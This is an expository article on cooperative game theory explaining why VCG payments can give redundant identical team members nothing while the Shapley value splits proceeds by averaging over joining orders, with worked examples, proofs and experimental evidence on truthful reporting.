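# Why VCG payments can leave identical team members with nothing, and what the Shapley value does instead

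## Team value, marginal contribution and orderings

Game theory has two well-known rules for deciding what each person should receive when several people earn something together. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which economists developed for auctions and decisions about shared projects, gives each person a gain equal to what the whole group would lose if that person left. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, gives each person the average amount they add when they join, taken over every order in which the group could have assembled.

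Take a team of two, Ana and Ben, and a single job worth 100 that either of them can do alone. If Ana leaves, Ben does the job and the team still earns 100. If Ben leaves, Ana does it. The team loses nothing either way, so each has a marginal contribution of 0, and a rule that pays marginal contributions leaves both with nothing although the team has earned 100. Under the Shapley value they get 50 each. (The work costs neither of them anything, so payment and net gain are the same amount.)

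A payment rule may be meant to draw out information that only the members have, as Groves (1973) wanted from the managers of a firm's subunits in *Incentives in Teams*. It may instead be meant to motivate work that members could otherwise leave to each other, the problem Holmstrom (1982) took up in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, or to divide a sum fairly. VCG comes out of the work on information, and people mostly use the Shapley value for division, so a disagreement between the two doesn't necessarily mean that either is mistaken.

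### Team value and what a departure costs

Let $N$ be the full team and $S$ any group of its members. The team value $v(S)$ is what the members of $S$ would earn together, without the rest of the team, and $v(N)$ is what the full team earns. The empty group earns nothing, so $v(\varnothing) = 0$. For Ana and Ben, $v$ is 100 for each alone and 100 for the pair.

Describing each group by a single number is quite a simplification, and Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, set out the assumptions behind it. Members must be able to measure their gains on a common scale and transfer them to one another, which in practice means the gains are money. Outsiders must also be able to do their worst to the group without badly hurting themselves. Otherwise $v(S)$, which is what $S$ can secure whatever everyone else does, is too low. Both conditions are fairly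 reasonable for a team splitting the proceeds of a job.

The marginal contribution of member $i$ is

$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}),$$

the full team's earnings minus what it would earn without $i$. For Ana that is 100 − 100 = 0. This is the quantity that matters for VCG: Maniyar (2026), in *Fair Combinatorial Auctions*, writes out the sums for an auction with many buyers, and each buyer's net gain comes to the total surplus with everyone present minus the total surplus without that buyer.

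Many authors use "marginal contribution" more loosely. In the textbook chapter *Cooperative Games*, it means what a player adds to the people who came earlier in some order. Funaki, Koriyama and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Pricing Mechanisms for Surplus Division*, use it for what a player adds to those who move later in a bargaining procedure. Such amounts can be large even when the full team would lose nothing without the player. For example, Ana adds 100 when she is the first to join. Machine-learning researchers have a less ambiguous name for the loss to the full team, the "leave-one-out score", as in *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026).

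A member is redundant if the full team's value stays the same when they leave. A redundant member can still be useful. Ana, for example, can do the whole job alone and is redundant only because Ben is also on the team.

Two members $i$ and $j$ are identical if they add the same amount to every group that contains neither of them, that is, if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every such group $S$. The lecture slides *The Shapley Value and the Core* call such members "interchangeable". Ana and Ben are identical. Each is also redundant, which is a different property because testing it means comparing the team with and without that member rather than comparing the two members with each other.

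Members are substitutes if each of them adds less the more others are already present. Formally, whenever $S$ is part of a larger group $T$ and $i$ belongs to neither,

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \;\geq\; v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T).$$

Mathematicians call a $v$ with this property submodular. *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026) studies how an online platform should pay the people who supply its content. It gives the usual reason to expect submodularity, which is that a newcomer adds a lot to a young platform and much less to one already full of similar material. If the inequality is reversed, so that each member adds more when more others are present, the members are complements and $v$ is supermodular. Game theorists also call such games convex, after Shapley's *Cores of convex games* (1971). If the inequality always holds with equality, the members are independent.

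Auction theorists also have a weaker notion of substitutes, which Maniyar defines using only departures from the full group. Removing several buyers together must reduce $v$ by at least the sum of the losses from removing each one alone. Ana and Ben satisfy this condition, since removing both reduces it by 100 and the two single losses add up to 0. Every submodular $v$ satisfies the condition, but so do some that are not submodular.

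### The Shapley value, order by order

To calculate a Shapley value, imagine the team assembling one person at a time, and credit each person with the rise in team value at the moment they arrive. Do this for every possible order and take the average. With two members there are two orders:

- Ana arrives, then Ben. Ana adds 100 and Ben adds 0.
- Ben arrives, then Ana. Ben adds 100 and Ana adds 0.

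Ana's average is (100 + 0)/2 = 50, and so is Ben's. The orders are hypothetical. They cover all the situations in which Ana might join, and joining when Ben is already there is only one of them.

In symbols, let $n$ be the number of members and let $P$ be the set of people who arrive before $i$ in a given order. Then

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \big[\, v(P \cup \{i\}) - v(P) \,\big],$$

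where $n!$ (that is, $n \times (n-1) \times \dots \times 1$) is the number of orders. Many orders put the same people ahead of $i$, so it saves work to collect them:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \big[\, v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \,\big].$$

Here $|S|$ is the number of people in $S$. They can arrive before $i$ in $|S|!$ orders, and the remaining members can follow in $(n - |S| - 1)!$ orders. Dividing by $n!$ turns the count into an average. For Ana, $S$ is either empty or just Ben. Both cases have weight 1/2, which gives ½ × 100 + ½ × 0 = 50 again.

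When $S$ is everyone except $i$, the bracket is $i$'s marginal contribution, and its weight is $1/n$ because each member arrives last in $1/n$ of the orders. The Shapley value therefore includes the marginal contribution as the case where $i$ arrives last. If members are substitutes, a member adds least when arriving last, so nobody's Shapley value can be below their marginal contribution, which Anagnostides and colleagues prove and use. If members are complements, a member adds most when arriving last, so nobody's Shapley value can be above their marginal contribution.

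### Three teams of two

Ana and Ben's job is one of three simple cases. In each of them the pair together earns 100.

| Team | One member alone earns | Marginal contribution of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either member suffices | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Independent jobs worth 50 each | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| The job takes both members | 0 | 100 | 100/2 = 50 |

The two members are identical in every row, but their marginal contributions range from 0 to 100. The contributions are zero only in the top row, because only there are the members redundant as well as identical. In the bottom row each member is indispensable, so the two marginal contributions add up to twice what the team earns.

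More generally, suppose each member alone would earn $a$ and the pair earns 100. Whoever arrives first adds $a$ and whoever arrives second adds $100 - a$. Each member's marginal contribution is therefore $100 - a$, while the Shapley value is the average of the two amounts, which is 50 whatever $a$ is. If one person working alone would finish most of the job, so that $a = 80$, each member has a marginal contribution of 20. More overlap lowers the marginal contribution further, until it reaches zero at $a = 100$, where either member could do the whole job alone.

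It is also possible to be redundant without being identical to anyone. *The Shapley Value and the Core* has an example with four political parties, A, B, C and D, that hold 45, 25, 15 and 15 seats and need 51 votes to pass a bill worth $100 million. Remove any one party, even A, and the other three still have a majority. All four are redundant and all four marginal contributions are zero, although A is plainly in a stronger position than the rest. The Shapley value picks this up. A turns a losing group into a winning one whenever it arrives second or third, which is half of all orders, so its value is $50 million, and B, C and D get about $16.7 million each. (B has more seats than C or D, but those extra seats never change an outcome, so the three are identical.)

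### Larger and less tidy teams

Most real teams are neither pure substitutes nor pure complements. *Cooperative Games* works through a party of three adventurers, Ren, Azel and Quinn, who win 1,000 gold coins. Each of them alone would have won nothing. Ren and Azel together would have won 900, Ren and Quinn 400, and Azel and Quinn 600. Three people can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | Ren adds | Azel adds | Quinn adds |
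|---|---|---|---|
| Ren, Azel, Quinn | 0 | 900 | 100 |
| Ren, Quinn, Azel | 0 | 600 | 400 |
| Azel, Ren, Quinn | 900 | 0 | 100 |
| Azel, Quinn, Ren | 400 | 0 | 600 |
| Quinn, Ren, Azel | 400 | 600 | 0 |
| Quinn, Azel, Ren | 400 | 600 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 350 | 450 | 200 |

Each row adds up to 1,000 because its entries are the steps in value from an empty group to the full team, so the averages also add up to 1,000. A member's marginal contribution is their entry when they arrive last, which is 400 for Ren, 600 for Azel and 100 for Quinn, or 1,100 in all. Ren adds nothing to an empty group, 900 once Azel is there, and 400 once both Azel and Quinn are there, so what Ren adds rises and then falls as the group grows. Ren and Azel have Shapley values below their marginal contributions. Quinn's Shapley value is twice Quinn's marginal contribution, even though Ren and Azel can produce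 900 of the 1,000 without Quinn.

The Shapley value also requires much more information than marginal contributions do. To calculate the marginal contributions of ten people, we need only eleven numbers, which are the earnings of the full team and of each of the ten possible teams of nine. The exact Shapley value generally depends on the earnings of all 1,023 possible groups, most of which will never have worked together. It is usually estimated by averaging each person's marginal contribution over a random sample of the orders in which people could join the team.

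When all but one of the players are identical, symmetry shortens the calculation, because the identical players have equal Shapley values and only the other player's value has to be averaged over the orderings. In Shapley's 1967 paper, a landlord owns a cornfield, the other $n - 1$ players are identical landless peasants, and $f(k)$ is the value of the crop that $k$ labourers can raise. If the landlord arrives in position $k$, after $k - 1$ peasants, the landlord adds $f(k-1)$. The landlord's Shapley value is the average of this over the $n$ positions, and the peasants split the rest equally. Shapley compared this with what he called the "pure competition" solution, in which every labourer earns a wage equal to their marginal productivity at full production. This wage is the same as a peasant's marginal contribution. He noted that it can be higher or lower than the Shapley value, depending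 on the shape of $f$. Suppose there are two peasants, who together raise a crop worth 100. If one alone could raise 95, each has a marginal contribution of 5 and a Shapley value of 17.5. If one alone could raise only 65, the figures are 35 and 22.5.

In another model from the same paper, some players again have a marginal contribution of zero. Each player owns one right-hand or one left-hand glove, a pair sells for $1, and an odd glove is worthless. With eight right gloves and seven left ones, any one owner of a right glove is redundant, because the other seven can still complete all the pairs. The same is true with eight right gloves and only one left glove. In both markets, the marginal contribution of a right glove's owner is zero, and so is the competitive price of a right glove. The owner's Shapley value is about 34 cents with seven left gloves and a little over 1 cent with one.

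## The case for paying marginal contribution: how VCG works and why it can pay zero

Paying people their marginal contribution can leave useful members with nothing, as it does Ana and Ben. Economists defend the rule because a team's organiser usually doesn't know what the work costs each member, or how productive each would be, and has to ask them. Under most payment rules, someone can gain by answering falsely, and the organiser may then pick the wrong people or the wrong plan. VCG removes that gain, but the way it does so also produces the zero payments.

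### Groves's managers

Groves considered a firm whose units are independent except that head office makes a decision affecting all of them, such as how to divide a scarce resource. Each manager knows something about their own unit that head office does not, for example how much more it would produce with more of the resource. If managers keep their own unit's profit, they can gain by exaggerating how much the resource would help, because their extra share comes at the expense of other units.

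Groves compared an ordinary wage with a share in the firm's total profit. If workers receive the wage only when they make the right decision, the head has to know what that decision was, and in this firm the head would need the managers' own information to know that. Profit sharing avoids this problem because every manager wants total profit to be as large as possible, but one manager's bad decision lowers everyone's pay.

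Under Groves's own rule, each manager receives

$$\text{own unit's payoff} \;+\; \text{expected payoffs of everyone else} \;-\; \text{a constant}.$$

The head calculates the middle term from the managers' messages, assuming that the messages are honest and that everyone will then make the best decisions. The constant, which Groves compared to the price of a franchise, stays the same whatever the manager reports. When the decision is about a scarce resource, the last two terms together work like a charge for the amount the unit takes, at a price that may differ between units.

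Groves proved that honesty is an equilibrium under this rule: if the other managers report honestly and decide well, each manager does worse by doing anything else. The proof requires the managers' private information to be independent, so that no manager can learn about one unit from news of another. Holmström (1979), in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains*, credits a stronger result to a 1975 paper by Groves and Loeb. If managers can report everything relevant that they know, honesty is best for each of them whatever the others report, which means that the rule is truthful in the full sense. (Edward Clarke had already proved this in 1971 for private information that a single number can express.)

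### Why honesty is best

The proof of the stronger result is short. Suppose the organiser has to choose a plan $d$, which settles who does what. Let $B(d)$ be the value of the finished work, which everyone knows, and let $u_i(d)$ be member $i$'s true payoff from the plan before any money changes hands. For a worker, $u_i(d)$ is minus the cost of the work that the plan assigns to them. The organiser doesn't know $u_i$ and sees only a report, $r_i$. The organiser chooses the plan with the largest reported surplus,

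$$B(d) + \sum_{j} r_j(d),$$

and pays member $i$ the part of this sum that comes from everything except $i$'s own report, minus some amount $h_i$ that does not depend on $i$'s report. Member $i$'s net gain is therefore

$$u_i(d) + B(d) + \sum_{j \neq i} r_j(d) - h_i.$$

Member $i$'s report affects this only by changing the plan, and $i$ would most like the plan that maximises the first three terms. If $i$ reports honestly, so that $r_i = u_i$, the organiser maximises exactly those three terms, so no other report can lead to a better plan for $i$. This holds whether or not the other members are honest, so $i$ need not guess their reports. If everyone is honest, the plan is also the efficient one.

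Each member's interest also matches the team's in other ways. Member $i$ can't affect $h_i$, so member $i$'s net gain changes one for one with the total surplus. A worker who finds a cheaper way to do an assigned job keeps the entire saving, whereas a worker on a half share would keep half of it.

The proof relies on assumptions about the members. Each member's payoff must be the value or cost of the plan to them, plus or minus money, and they must know their own costs without needing information that others hold. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, show how a spending limit can also spoil the result. Two licences are for sale, and bidder A values each at \$1 billion but cannot bid more than \$1.2 billion in total. Bidder B bids \$800 million for one licence. If a third bidder, C, bids nothing, A's best outcome is to win both licences. A can do that by bidding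 \$1.2 billion for the pair, but only if A bids less than \$400 million for a single licence. Otherwise the auctioneer gets a higher total by giving one licence to A and the other to B. If C bids \$1.1 billion for one licence, A can win only the other, and must bid more than \$800 million for it to beat B. So A's best bid depends on what C does. An employer with a fixed wage budget faces a similar problem, because the rule assumes there is enough money to pay everyone.

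### Where the zero comes from

Let $W(S)$ be the largest surplus, meaning value minus cost, that the members of $S$ could produce by themselves according to their reports. When member $i$ is honest, the first three terms of the net gain add up to $W(N)$, so the net gain is

$$W(N) - h_i.$$

Nothing described so far makes anyone's gain zero. Ana and Ben's job is worth 100 and costs neither of them anything, so $W(N) = 100$. If the organiser subtracts nothing, each of them gains 100. If the organiser subtracts 50 from each, each gains 50, which happens to be their Shapley value. Only subtracting 100 from each leaves them with zero. Their incentive to report honestly is the same in all three cases.

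The zero comes from Clarke's choice of the subtracted term. Clarke set $h_i$ equal to $W(N \setminus \{i\})$, the best surplus that the others could have produced without $i$. The organiser works this out from the other members' reports alone, so $i$ cannot influence it and the proof of honesty still goes through. Member $i$'s net gain is now

$$W(N) - W(N \setminus \{i\}),$$

which is $i$'s marginal contribution to total surplus. When the work costs nothing, $W$ is the same as the team value $v$, so this is the marginal contribution to $v(N)$, which is zero for Ana.

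Clarke's term has two advantages over a constant fixed beforehand. The organiser can always leave $i$ out of the plan, so $W(N)$ is at least as large as $W(N \setminus \{i\})$ and nobody can lose by taking part. If the best plan has no role for $i$, the two surpluses are equal and $i$ receives nothing. A constant guarantees neither. Suppose the organiser decides in advance to subtract 50 from Ana's and Ben's payments, and the job then turns out to cost either of them 60. The surplus is 40, and each of them ends up with 40 − 50 = −10.

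Vickrey's 1961 auction follows the same formula. The highest bidder wins the item and pays the second-highest bid. If the bids are 10 and 8, the winner pays 8 and gains 2, which is also the difference between the value of the item's best use with the winner present and without. Ausubel and Milgrom use the name VCG for the general mechanism that combines Vickrey's auction with the work of Clarke and Groves.

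### A job with private costs

Suppose the job is still worth 100, but doing it costs Ana and Ben something, and only they know how much. Each reports a cost. A member's payment is their net gain plus the cost of any work they do.

| Workers the job takes | Cost to Ana, Ben | $W(N)$ | Surplus without Ana, without Ben | Payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30, 30 | 70 | 70, 70 | 30 to whoever does the job | 0 and 0 |
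| One | 30, 50 | 70 | 50, 70 | 50 to Ana | 20 and 0 |
| Both | 30, 30 | 40 | 0, 0 | 70 to each | 40 and 40 |

In the top row, whoever gets the job receives 30 for work that costs them 30, and the other does no work and receives no money, so both have a net gain of zero. When people say that VCG pays replaceable members nothing, they are generally describing a payment that covers the cost of the work and leaves no gain. The payment is literally zero only if the work costs nothing or the calculation ignores the cost. A team can easily ignore the cost when it divides its proceeds after the work is done. If Ana and Ben have each already spent 30 on the same job, and the rule counts only the 100 it brought in, both get zero and lose 30. An organiser who had asked for costs beforehand would have given the job to only one of them.

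In the middle row Ana's payment is 50, which is Ben's cost, and she cannot raise it by changing her report. Any report below 50 gets her the job at the same price, and any report above 50 loses her the job and her gain of 20. If her true cost were 60, she could get the job by reporting 45, but she would receive 50 and lose 10. If the employer instead accepted the lowest quote and paid it, Ana would want to quote slightly less than Ben's cost, which she doesn't know. If she guessed 50 and Ben's cost was 40, the job would go to Ben, although Ana could do it for 30. Ausubel and Milgrom list as one of VCG's virtues that bidders have no reason to spend money finding out about their rivals.

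When the job takes both of them, each person's marginal contribution is the whole surplus of 40. Each receives 70, which comes to 140 for a job worth 100, so somebody has to cover the missing 40. Neither can gain by lying here either, because the job goes ahead as long as Ana reports no more than 70, and she is then paid 70 whatever she reports.

### How hard the zero is to avoid

An organiser who dislikes the top row might prefer to cover the worker's cost and split the surplus equally. With costs of 30 and 50, the surplus is 70, so Ana would receive 30 + 35 = 65 and Ben 35. But if Ana reports a cost of 40, the surplus appears to be 60 and she receives 40 + 30 = 70, gaining 5 by lying. Any amount she adds to her reported cost raises her reimbursement by that full amount but reduces her share of the surplus by only half of it.

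For the one-worker job, no other rule can do better if it must be truthful, always give the job to the cheaper worker, and pay nothing to the other. If Ben reports 50, any report below 50 gets Ana the job, so all of these reports must bring the same payment. Otherwise she would pick whichever one paid most. If that payment were 45 and Ana's cost were 48, she would do better to overstate her cost and lose the job. If it were 55 and her cost were 52, she would do better to claim a cost below 50 and take the job from Ben. The same problem arises with any other payment below or above 50, so the payment must be exactly 50. If Ben reports 30, the same reasoning gives a payment of 30, and Ana, whose cost is also 30, gains nothing.

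Ausubel and Milgrom prove this in general, building on Holmström's earlier result. Among mechanisms in which people simply report their valuations, VCG is the only one that makes honesty best for everyone whatever the others report, always produces the efficient outcome, and involves no payments to or from losing bidders. The theorem places two conditions on the set of possible valuations. First, any valuation in the set can be changed smoothly into any other without leaving the set. Second, the set includes the valuation that puts zero on everything, because a bidder with that valuation is sure to lose and therefore has a known payoff of zero. The equivalent worker is one whose cost is so high that no efficient plan would use them.

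The argument about Ana relied on the smoothness condition when it assumed that costs of 48 and 52 were possible. Suppose instead that everyone knows each worker's cost is either 30 or 50. Both report 30, and ties go to Ben. The organiser can pay Ben anything from 30 to 50. If his cost is 30, he is willing to report it, and if it were 50, he would not gain by claiming 30. He can therefore have a net gain of up to 20, where VCG would give him zero. This works only because nobody can have a cost of, say, 35. With a payment of 40, a worker whose cost was 35 would report 30 and take the job from someone with a lower cost.

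Holmström had worked out how far such exceptions go. He dropped the condition about losing bidders and asked which schemes are truthful and efficient. When the possible valuations are smoothly connected, every such scheme is a Groves scheme, meaning that it has the form above with some choice of $h_i$. Any convex set of valuations qualifies, meaning any set that contains all the weighted averages of its members. Examples include the set where a worker's cost can be any number between 0 and 100, the set of all continuous valuations, and the much smaller set of concave quadratic ones. Holmström constructed a two-person example in which another scheme works, where each of the first person's possible valuations has a kink at exactly the point that matters. But he judged that restricting people's possible preferences does not usually produce new truthful schemes. He considered this a negative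 result, because Groves schemes have undesirable features that an organiser who wants truthfulness has to accept.

Holmström's result leaves $h_i$ free, so the organiser can avoid the zero by paying Ana and Ben each a lump sum on top of VCG, as long as neither can affect their own lump sum by what they report. Suppose each lump sum is 35. When both costs are 30, the payments come to 30 + 35 + 35 = 100, which is everything the job earned, and each member gains 35. But when the costs are 30 and 50, the payments come to 50 + 35 + 35 = 120, and the extra 20 has to come from outside the team. Tying each person's lump sum to the other's report can reduce this shortfall. For instance, Ana could get half of the surplus that Ben could have produced alone, and vice versa. With costs of 30 and 30, the total is again 100. With costs of 30 and 50, Ana gets 50 + 25 and Ben gets 35, for a total of 110.

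Weakening the honesty requirement also helps less than one might expect. Suppose honesty only has to be best on average, given that the others are honest. Ausubel and Milgrom show that if people's valuations are independent draws, and the other conditions hold, each person's payment must still equal the VCG payment on average, though it can differ in particular cases.

Two workers who seem identical beforehand may still have different costs when the job comes up. If their costs are independent and uniform between 0 and 100, the average gap between them is about 33. Under VCG the worker with the lower cost gains the whole gap, so each can expect to gain about 17. This expected gain shrinks quickly as more such workers join, because the gap between the two lowest costs gets smaller and each worker is less likely to have the lowest. With ten workers, it is about 0.9 each. The worker who gets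 the job gains nothing only if someone else could do it at the same cost.

### Spare members and diminishing returns

The example of Ana and Ben extends to any number of identical members. Suppose a team has $n$ members, the work costs nothing, and the team earns 100 if at least $k$ members are present and nothing otherwise. If $n$ is greater than $k$, the team still earns 100 without any one member, so each member's marginal contribution is 0. If $n$ equals $k$, the team earns nothing without any one member, so each member's marginal contribution is 100, and the contributions add up to $100k$. For example, if the job takes three people, VCG pays 100 to each member of a team of three but nothing to the members of a team of four.

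When workers' costs are private, the organiser assigns the $k$ cheapest workers. If the job would still be worth doing with a replacement, each of them receives the cost of the cheapest worker left out, who would be that replacement. Suppose a job worth 100 needs two people, and only two are available, with costs of 10 and 20. They receive 80 and 90, or 170 in all. If a third worker with a cost of 35 becomes available, the original two still do the job but receive only 35 each, so their net gains fall from 70 each to 25 and 15. Adding a fourth worker with a cost of 50 changes nothing. If all the costs were equal, a single spare worker would reduce everyone's net gain to zero.

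Most teams don't have such a sharp threshold. Suppose a team has three identical members, and one alone would earn 60, a pair would earn 90 and all three together earn 100. Each member's marginal contribution to the full team is 10, and these contributions total 30. If the figures are instead 10, 40 and 100, each member's marginal contribution is 60, for a total of 180. In both cases the full team earns 100, so by symmetry each member's Shapley value is 33.3.

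Members can also get very little without being redundant. Suppose several people work separately on a problem, each with an independent 50% chance of solving it, and the team earns 100 if anyone does. The expected team value is 50 with one person, 75 with two and about 97 with five. A fifth person matters only if the other four all fail, which happens one time in sixteen, and then solves the problem half the time. Each of the five therefore has a marginal contribution of about 3.1, or 15.6 in total. With ten people, each contributes about 0.1 at the margin, and all ten would together receive less than 1 out of an expected 99.9.

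### What the marginal contributions add up to

Members' marginal contributions add up to at most $v(N)$ when the members are substitutes, and to at least $v(N)$ when they are complements.

To prove it, number the members from 1 to $n$ in any order and let them join one at a time. Let $S_i$ be the group already present when member $i$ joins. The steps add up to the full value:

$$v(N) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\, v(S_i \cup \{i\}) - v(S_i) \,\big].$$

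Everyone in $S_i$ is also in $N \setminus \{i\}$, the full team without $i$. If members are substitutes, $i$ adds at least as much to the smaller group as to the larger one, so

$$v(S_i \cup \{i\}) - v(S_i) \;\geq\; v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

Adding this up over all members gives

$$v(N) \;\geq\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\, v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}) \,\big].$$

Ausubel and Milgrom use the same step in proving a more detailed result about auctions. If members are complements, both inequalities reverse and the marginal contributions add up to at least $v(N)$. If members are independent, the two sides are equal. In the team with values 60, 90 and 100, the members add 60, 30 and 10 as they join, but each member's marginal contribution is only the last step, 10, so the marginal contributions add up to 30. With values of 10, 40 and 100, the last step is the largest, 60, and they add up to 180.

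Maniyar's condition on removing several people at once is weaker than the definition of substitutes, but it is enough to prove the upper bound. When everyone is removed, the condition is exactly this bound. In teams that mix the two kinds of relationship, the marginal contributions can add up to more or less than the team's total value. The three adventurers' marginal contributions added up to 1,100 against winnings of 1,000, and those of the four political parties added up to zero.

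The same argument applies to $W$ when members have costs, but it then limits net gains instead of payments. When the job needed both Ana and Ben, their net gains totaled 80 and the surplus was 40.

### Whether people do report honestly

The case for VCG depends on people seeing that reporting truthfully is in their best interest, and experimenters have tested whether they do. Several of the experiments concern budgeting in firms, as Groves's paper does. *Groves Mechanism vs Profit Sharing for Corporate Budgeting* (Arnold, Ponick and Schenk-Mathes, 2006) reviews these and reports a new one. Waller and Bishop found in 1990 that 48% of reports under a Groves scheme were truthful, 33% were too high and 19% were too low. This was still an improvement on paying managers according to their own division's profit. Chow, Hirst and Shields also found in 1994 that a Groves scheme produced more truthful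 reports than two alternatives, one of which was pay based on division profit. In a 2000 experiment by Chow, Hwang and Liao, people misreported less often and by smaller amounts under the Groves scheme than under another incentive formula from the theoretical literature, but they misreported less still when their pay depended on division profit and a third player allocated resources and carried out audits.

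Arnold and colleagues point out that these comparisons were rather favourable to Groves. None of the incentive formulas it was compared with suits a firm whose divisions compete for the same resource, and in theory none makes honest reporting the best strategy there. Profit sharing is a stronger alternative because honest reporting is an equilibrium under it, although not the only one.

The participants were 198 students and employees of a German technical university. Each managed one of two divisions that shared 120 units of a resource. In every round, participants learned their own division's productivity, a number from 1.4 to 2.1, and reported it to a computer that played headquarters and allocated the resource according to the reports. After 12 training rounds against a simulated partner, they played 10 rounds for money with the same anonymous person. Under the Groves scheme, a participant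 earned 10% of their own division's actual profit plus 10% of the profit implied by the other division's report. Under profit sharing, both participants earned 10% of the firm's actual profit.

Under the Groves scheme, 44% of reports were truthful, 37% were too high and 19% were too low, much as in Waller and Bishop's experiment. People did not become more honest over the ten rounds. Profit sharing, which gives a weaker theoretical guarantee, produced 49% truthful reports. Misreporting, together with the pay that resulted from it, cost headquarters an average of 3.03 per pair in each round under Groves and 1.26 under profit sharing, though a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. When partners could exchange messages before reporting, the difference became much larger and clearly significant. Truthful reports rose to 73% under profit sharing and fell to 22% under Groves, where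 most pairs agreed to overstate.

Many participants seem not to have understood the Groves scheme. In a questionnaire after the version without messages, only 63% correctly answered that honesty would be best in a single round if they already knew their partner's report. Those who thought it best to overstate did so by 0.17 on average, and those who answered correctly overstated by 0.07. The incentives were also quite weak. A participant with a true productivity of 1.8, whose partner also reported 1.8, earned 8.4 points from any report between 1.5 and 2.1. The same researchers ran another version with messages in which each participant had a 10% chance of being audited each round and lost that round's earnings if caught misreporting. Honesty was then strictly the best choice, and 64% of reports were truthful.

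These figures are evidence about Groves's rule in general, but weaker evidence about payment by marginal contribution. Arnold and colleagues set the subtracted term to zero, as earlier budgeting experiments had done. Participants therefore kept their whole share of the other division's reported profit, and being replaceable could not reduce anyone's pay to zero.

Experiments on public projects do include Clarke's term. A group decides whether to go ahead with a project, and under a rule called the pivotal mechanism, a member pays only if their report changes the decision. Mori and Kawagoe (2001) tested this rule in the laboratory and pointed out that in any given situation, some false report does just as well for a person as the truth. The incentives in the budgeting experiment have the same weakness. The advantage of honesty is clear only to someone who considers all the situations that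 might arise, and subjects found it hard to see. A more recent experiment, *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism*, compares the rule with letting people decide how much to contribute. Voluntary contributions did better on several measures, including the group's total surplus. However, the subjects in that experiment knew one another's payoffs, whereas Groves designed his rule for a head office that has to rely on what its managers report.

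## The case for the Shapley value: averaging over every ordering

When a team already knows what each group of its members could earn and only has to divide the proceeds, it has no private information to draw out, so the main argument for VCG does not apply. Marginal contribution is also an odd way to divide money, because it measures every member as if they were the last to arrive, although only one person can be last. Ana and Ben each have a marginal contribution of 0 because the other is already there.

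The marginal contributions are therefore the last entries from different orders, so they need not add up to $v(N)$ as the entries in a single order do.

A team could avoid this by paying each member what they add in one fixed order, but the payments would then depend on the order. If Ana comes first, she gets 100 and Ben gets nothing. The lecture notes *The Shapley value* give the example of people buying a product in bulk. The first members may face large setup costs, while later members join a group already big enough for a discount. Averaging over all orders gives each member the same chance of every place in the order. Shapley described the result as an unbiased measure of what a player can expect to add to a group that forms at random.

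A team could count some orders more heavily than others, and the payments would still add up to $v(N)$. The argument for equal weights comes from the conditions, or axioms, that Shapley set out in 1953.

### Shapley's axioms

The usual modern version has four:

- **Budget balance.** The payments add up to $v(N)$.
- **Symmetry.** Identical members receive the same payment.
- **Null member.** Someone who adds nothing to any group receives nothing.
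- **Additivity.** If the team value is the sum of the values of two jobs, each member's payment is the sum of what they would receive for the two jobs separately.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value* lists only three axioms, as Shapley did, because his first covers both budget balance and null members. Ana is redundant but not null, because she adds 100 to the empty group.

Marginal contribution satisfies every axiom except budget balance. Paying everyone an equal share fails only the null-member axiom, and paying by one fixed order fails only symmetry. Dividing the money equally among everyone who is not null fails only additivity. Suppose Ana alone can do a job worth 60, and a second job worth 40 takes both her and Ben. If the team divides the money job by job, Ana gets 60 + 20 = 80 and Ben gets 20. If it treats the two jobs as one, neither member is null, and they get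 50 each.

Only the Shapley value satisfies all four. The proof splits the team value into synergies. The synergy $d(T)$ of a group $T$ is whatever $T$ earns beyond the synergies of the smaller groups inside it, so that for every group $S$

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} d(T).$$

We calculate $d(T)$ for single members first and then for larger groups, which gives exactly one value for each group. Ana and Ben each have a synergy of 100 alone. Their synergy as a pair is 100 − 200 = −100, which corrects for counting the same job twice.

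Now imagine each synergy as a separate job that brings in $d(T)$ if everyone in $T$ is present and nothing otherwise. People outside $T$ are null in that job and get nothing. The members of $T$ are identical in it, so by symmetry and budget balance each gets $d(T)/|T|$. By additivity, member $i$'s total payment must be

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{d(T)}{|T|}.$$

The axioms therefore allow at most one rule, and the average over all orders satisfies them all, so it is that rule. The formula gives Ana 100 − 100/2 = 50. The three adventurers' synergy as a trio is 1,000 − 1,900 = −900, so Ren gets 450 + 200 − 300 = 350, as before.

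A team with one indispensable member shows the effect of the axioms more clearly. An employer's workshop earns 100 if the employer and at least one of two workers, Clara and Dan, are there, and nothing otherwise. The employer has a synergy of 100 with each worker, and the three together have a synergy of 100 − 200 = −100. Splitting each synergy equally among its members gives the employer a Shapley value of 50 + 50 − 33.3 = 66.7 and each worker 50 − 33.3 = 16.7. Averaging over the orders gives the same values. The employer adds 100 except when arriving first, which happens in a third of the orders. Clara adds 100 only when she arrives second, just after the employer, which happens in one order out of six.

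### Doubts about additivity

Additivity is the hardest of these axioms to defend as a principle of fairness. Suppose the three people in the workshop took on an extra job that needs all of them and is also worth 100. Every group would then earn exactly what it would earn from two other jobs, each worth 100, one of which needs the employer and Clara and the other the employer and Dan. Clara would receive 50 from those two jobs. Her share of the extra job is 33.3, so additivity leaves her 16.7 for the original one. Someone could object that Clara's situation is quite different in the two cases, because she and Dan can replace each other in the original job, while each of the two other jobs can be done by only one of them.

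*The Shapley value* defends additivity where $v$ is an expected payoff or where people share the costs of separate services. It describes the axiom as less convincing when nothing is known about the two games being added, because the combined game may lead people to behave in ways that have little to do with either game alone. Hart (1990), in *Advances in Value Theory*, suggests reading the axiom in terms of averages. If one of two equally likely games is about to take place, a player's value beforehand is the average of their values in the two games. This version is easier to accept, at least for people who don't mind risk.

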